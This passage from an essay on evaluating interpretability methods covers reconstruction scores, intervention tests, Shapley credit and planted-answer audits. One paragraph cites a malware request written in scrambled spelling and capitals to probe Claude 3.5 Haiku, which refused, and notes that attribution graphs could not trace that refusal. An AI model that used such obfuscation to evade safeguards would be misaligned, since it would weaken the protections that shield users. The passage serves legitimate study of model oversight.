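A worst-case figure can be misleading. The extreme percentages can come from prompts where the full model scores the two names almost equally, because the percentage is then calculated by dividing by a difference close to zero. Reporting the differences themselves avoids this problem. The worst case in a sample may also be far from the worst case in use. A description that passes on all of 100 prompts, the number Zhuo and colleagues used, could still fail on up to about 3% of similar prompts. They also used only prompts where the model predicted the right token,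 so their scores don't cover its mistakes.

Single cases can show where a method breaks down. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal. An average over ordinary prompts would hide this failure, which is important to anyone studying attempts to manipulate a model.

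### Predicting the effect of an intervention

A description of a mechanism should predict what happens when someone interferes with the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the researchers' graphs assigned to each pair of features (1 would mean identical orderings).

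They also made the same change to activations in the original model and in the simplified model behind the graph. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The match got much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. It was also slightly worse for larger dictionaries, even though these reconstruct better, so a rising FVE can't replace this test.

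Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how MLPs and transcoders respond to very small changes in their input. In the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, the most active neurons alone, without any correction, matched the MLP's responses at least as well as a full transcoder did. Most of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP came from features that closely copied a single neuron.

Šekrst and Geld object that a graph drawn from a transcoder explains the transcoder first, and explains the original model only if the two work alike. But they accept that interventions provide a partly independent check. Researchers measure an intervention's effect in the original model, so a transcoder that misrepresents that model will tend to predict effects that don't occur.

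These tests are still coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed groups of related features together, tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They mostly checked whether the effects went in the expected direction. It would be stricter to choose the layer and predict the size of the effect in advance, and to report failures, as in the NLA experiment on rhymes.

### Models with known answers

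Researchers can avoid some of these uncertainties by studying a network whose workings they know. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a test model of this kind, on which a transcoder had an error of 1% and an SAE had an error of 3.8%. Both errors look excellent, but the directions the transcoder and SAE found had average cosine similarities of only 0.71 and 0.47 to the true ones. The method with the lower error also recovered the directions better in this test, but no one could have worked out from either error how far off the directions were.

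The correct circuit can also depend on how connections are removed, even when the program a network runs is known. Miller and colleagues studied tiny networks that a compiler had built from short programs. In one of them, a connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero breaks the network, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so whether it belongs in the correct circuit depends on which test is used. Three automatic search methods seemed to make mistakes on these networks, but all three scored perfectly once Miller and colleagues matched the answer key to the kind of removal the searches used.

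For large models, researchers have to plant the answers themselves, as they do in auditing games.

### Whether understanding can have a single percentage

It is useful for every team to report the same number. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the field is improving, and each team can pick the measure that makes its method look best. Ameisen and colleagues found replacement and completeness scores a useful guide when improving their transcoders, though they don't treat maximising those scores as a goal in itself.

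There is a convincing case for a shared benchmark, even if it isn't the only correct one. Statisticians calculate inflation from a basket of goods that they could have chosen differently, and the figure is still useful for comparing one year with the next. Interpretability researchers could likewise agree on a model, a body of text, a method of removal and a score, and then track that score for years. A score of 0.62 still wouldn't mean that we understand 62% of the model, because a different body of text or method of removal would give a different score.

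One argument against a single percentage is that a description can be good for one purpose and poor for another. The pruned neurons preserved Gemma's predictions better than transcoders did. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the transcoder feature they selected responded to the right phrase in 76% of cases, and the selected neuron almost never did. Which description captures more of the model therefore depends on what it is for. Ameisen and colleagues call the quality of their graphs "difficult to distill" into one number because it depends on whether people can interpret the features, whether the graph is sufficient to explain the output, and whether the model uses the mechanism the graph shows.

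A percentage also needs a total. A set of activations has a total variance, but nobody can list everything there is to understand about a model.

The other main argument is that causes acting together have no unique shares. In Northcott's example, Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty, and Watson would have fired if Holmes hadn't. Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with nobody firing, but none compared with Watson firing. Both answers are right, and there is no reason to settle on a figure between them. The same problem arises in GPT-2, where some attention heads take over when others fail.

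### Dividing the credit anyway

The Shapley value is a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors. To apply it to a network, one removes the parts in every possible order, records how much each removal changes the output, and averages the changes for each part.

In the earlier example with four losses, removing the reconstruction error raises the loss by 0.1 if we remove it first and by 0.5 if we remove the reconstruction first. The error's Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.3, which is 7.5% of the total rise of 4.0. The reconstruction accounts for the other 92.5%.

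Shapley shares always add up to the whole, and they don't depend on which part is removed first. They also give credit to backup features. If either of two features is enough to produce an output, removing only one has no effect, but each gets a share of one half.

Two features each get a share of one half whether both are needed, either is enough, or each supplies half of the output. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes these three mechanisms by combining two kinds of experiment, one that corrupts parts of a normal run and one that restores parts of a corrupted run. If both features are needed, corrupting one destroys the output and restoring one doesn't bring it back. If either is enough, corrupting one leaves the output unchanged and restoring one brings it back. If the effects add up, each experiment changes the output by half. Reporting both results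 is more informative than reporting their average.

Researchers who use Shapley shares still have to choose what replaces a removed part, how to measure the output, which text to use, and what counts as a part. Suppose an output requires both u and v, so each gets one half. If a larger dictionary splits u into two entries that are both needed, each of the three entries gets a third, and u's total share rises from one half to two thirds although the model hasn't changed. Computing the shares exactly is also impractical. A token with 300 active features has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, so researchers can only estimate the shares from a sample of orders.

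Lu and Bourrat suggest naming an intervention and reporting its effect instead. For the field where the reaction norms cross, they treat the 66% and 34% reductions in variance as two separate results, because nobody can give a plant both genotypes at once. Similarly, someone who plans to run a model on its reconstructions needs to know that dropping the error accounts for 2.5% of the total rise in loss, and the Shapley figure of 7.5% would mislead them. The researcher still has to choose the intervention, but readers can see the choice and ask for another if it doesn't fit their question.

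### Matching claims to measurements

In practice, then, a researcher should start from the claim and pick the measurement that could prove it wrong. FVE is enough for the first two claims in this table:

| Claim | Measurement that would support it |
|---|---|
| The description rebuilds most of the activation on this text. | FVE, with the formula, the text, the average error and the variance |
| This training run is improving reconstruction. | FVE at successive steps, on the same text |
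| The missing part matters little to the model's predictions. | Rise in loss and KL divergence when the model runs on reconstructions, with the baseline |
| The graph accounts for most of the influence on this output. | Replacement and completeness scores, with the number of active features |
| The model uses the mechanism described. | Effects of interventions, predicted in advance and then measured |
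| The method finds a model's true features. | Recovery of known features in test models, and interventions on single features in the real one |
| The written explanation is true. | Its claims checked against known facts, or by intervention if they concern the model's reasoning |
| The description also works on unusual text. | Separate scores for each kind of text, with the worst cases and the number of cases tested |
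| An audit would have found a problem of this kind. | Detection rate for similar problems that researchers planted |
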